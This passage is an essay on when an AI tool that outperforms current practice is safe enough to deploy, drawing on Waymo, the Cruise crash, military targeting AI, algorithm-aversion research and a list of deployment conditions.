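Both sides of this argument compare tools with drugs. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued that Waymo's first 100 million miles or so resemble the early trial results that lead researchers to stop a study because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) calls this position compelling but only a starting point for asking what good safety evidence requires. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the opposite analogy, that nobody would cut short the trial of a cancer drug because people die of cancer in the meantime. This analogy suits a tool with hardly any record, but Slotkin's fits better once the record is long.

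The value of waiting depends largely on whether the institution can reverse its decision. For example, a tool might have a 70% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 30% chance of causing 100 extra deaths a year, and one year of data would show which it does.

| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Use it now, and withdraw it after a bad first year | 670 |
| Run a silent trial for a year, then decide | 630 |
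| Use it now, with no way to withdraw it | 400 |

Waiting leads to 40 more deaths if the tool is easy to withdraw, but saves 230 lives if withdrawal is impossible. A hospital that has let its second radiologists go, or a clinic whose doctors are out of practice, may find that withdrawal has become impossible without anyone having decided that it should. Starting with one ward gives most of the information with a small part of the risk.

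Public trust can also be hard to recover. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in 2024. *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023) called 2023 a "catastrophic failure" of the industry's strategy of answering critics by insisting it was saving lives.

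The backlash Kalra warned about therefore happened to Cruise, but it didn't stop Waymo. Cruise's handling of the crash probably did as much damage as the crash itself. A company can report honestly when its early cars hurt someone, even though it can't promise that they never will.

### Who gains from a low standard

A company selling a tool has an interest in a standard the tool already meets. Koopman (2023), an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Congress that manufacturers had "significant incentives" to cut corners, and that permissive rules made too early would serve the industry rather than the public.

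Khlaaf and Myers West make the broadest version of this charge, about military AI, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening what its terms require.

Khlaaf and Myers West favour the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers calculate a risk and society decides whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now choose the acceptable risk themselves instead, and justify their choice by citing a race with China.

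They give examples of terms that have changed meaning. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit already set, but Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set the limit. "Red-teaming" once meant staging an attack to see how an organisation responded, and now often means trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Developers also offer scores on general puzzles as evidence that a model is suitable for military work, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements.

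Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a risk limit. They argue that Starr's generation didn't use it, because no human labour could replace a reactor, and that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. The second reason is better, because a language model in a targeting system can bring in dangers that the old system didn't have, such as an enemy tampering with its training data, and a comparison of ordinary error rates would miss them. But leaving out the human record altogether goes too far. If analysts working alone misidentify one building in 50, people living near the other targets have an interest in any tool that would reduce that rate.

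This standard is hard to apply in war because outsiders can't check whether a tool does better than human analysts. Companies keep the model secret, and armies keep its use secret and rarely publish how often their analysts are wrong. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the claims of people who want to sell the tool or use it.

A lower error rate can also lead to more errors in total. If a tool halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong building but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong buildings hit rises by half. This is hardly a concern for Waymo, because its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile and would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before such crashes increased. Waymo says travel would have to grow by over 80%, but that figure is too low.

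### Are people too hard on machines?

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety officials, complained that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human drivers' safety record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Psychologists have found a similar attitude in laboratory studies.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked volunteers to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. The volunteers then chose whether to bet their bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the experiments were their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even if they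 had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

Later work found that aversion to algorithms varies between people and can be reduced. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced national security forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

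These findings seem to conflict with automation bias, but much of the difference may come from whether people see the tool's errors. Dietvorst's volunteers learned after each forecast how far off the model had been. A radiologist or a police officer often never learns that the tool was wrong. People may abandon a good tool because they see its errors and follow a bad one because they don't, so an institution can't judge a tool's quality by how much its users trust it.

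Dietvorst's volunteers were clearly mistaken, since only their own money was at stake and the model would have earned them more. Wanting self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers by a wider margin is easier to defend. One absurd error by a machine may reveal a fault in thousands of copies, while one driver's lapse is weak evidence about other drivers. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them, and pedestrians don't choose to share the street with a robotaxi. In a 2019 survey in China, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. That standard is strict but short of perfection, and Waymo's cars already meet it on injury crashes.

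### When better is good enough

Doing better than present practice is a sufficient reason to use a tool if

- the comparison is with what the tool will really replace, and tests it together with the staff who will use it,
- its advantage is larger than any plausible error in either figure,
- no identifiable group ends up appreciably worse off,
- the institution would notice a shared fault and could stop it before it did great harm,
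- the institution can still go back to the old way of working, and
- someone who doesn't profit from the tool has checked the evidence.

These conditions justify using the tool, but its owner must still make cheap improvements afterwards, and the conditions don't address objections to the activity itself.

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden meets nearly all of the conditions, as long as the regions keep enough radiologists to return to double reading. Waymo's taxis also meet nearly all of them in the cities where they have driven most, although regulators need better data before a large expansion. The Met's cameras have a low rate of false alerts, but there is nothing to compare it with. AI targeting tools fail on the published evidence, because outsiders cannot see either error rate. A tool that falls short may still deserve a small trial, with a date for deciding whether to keep it.
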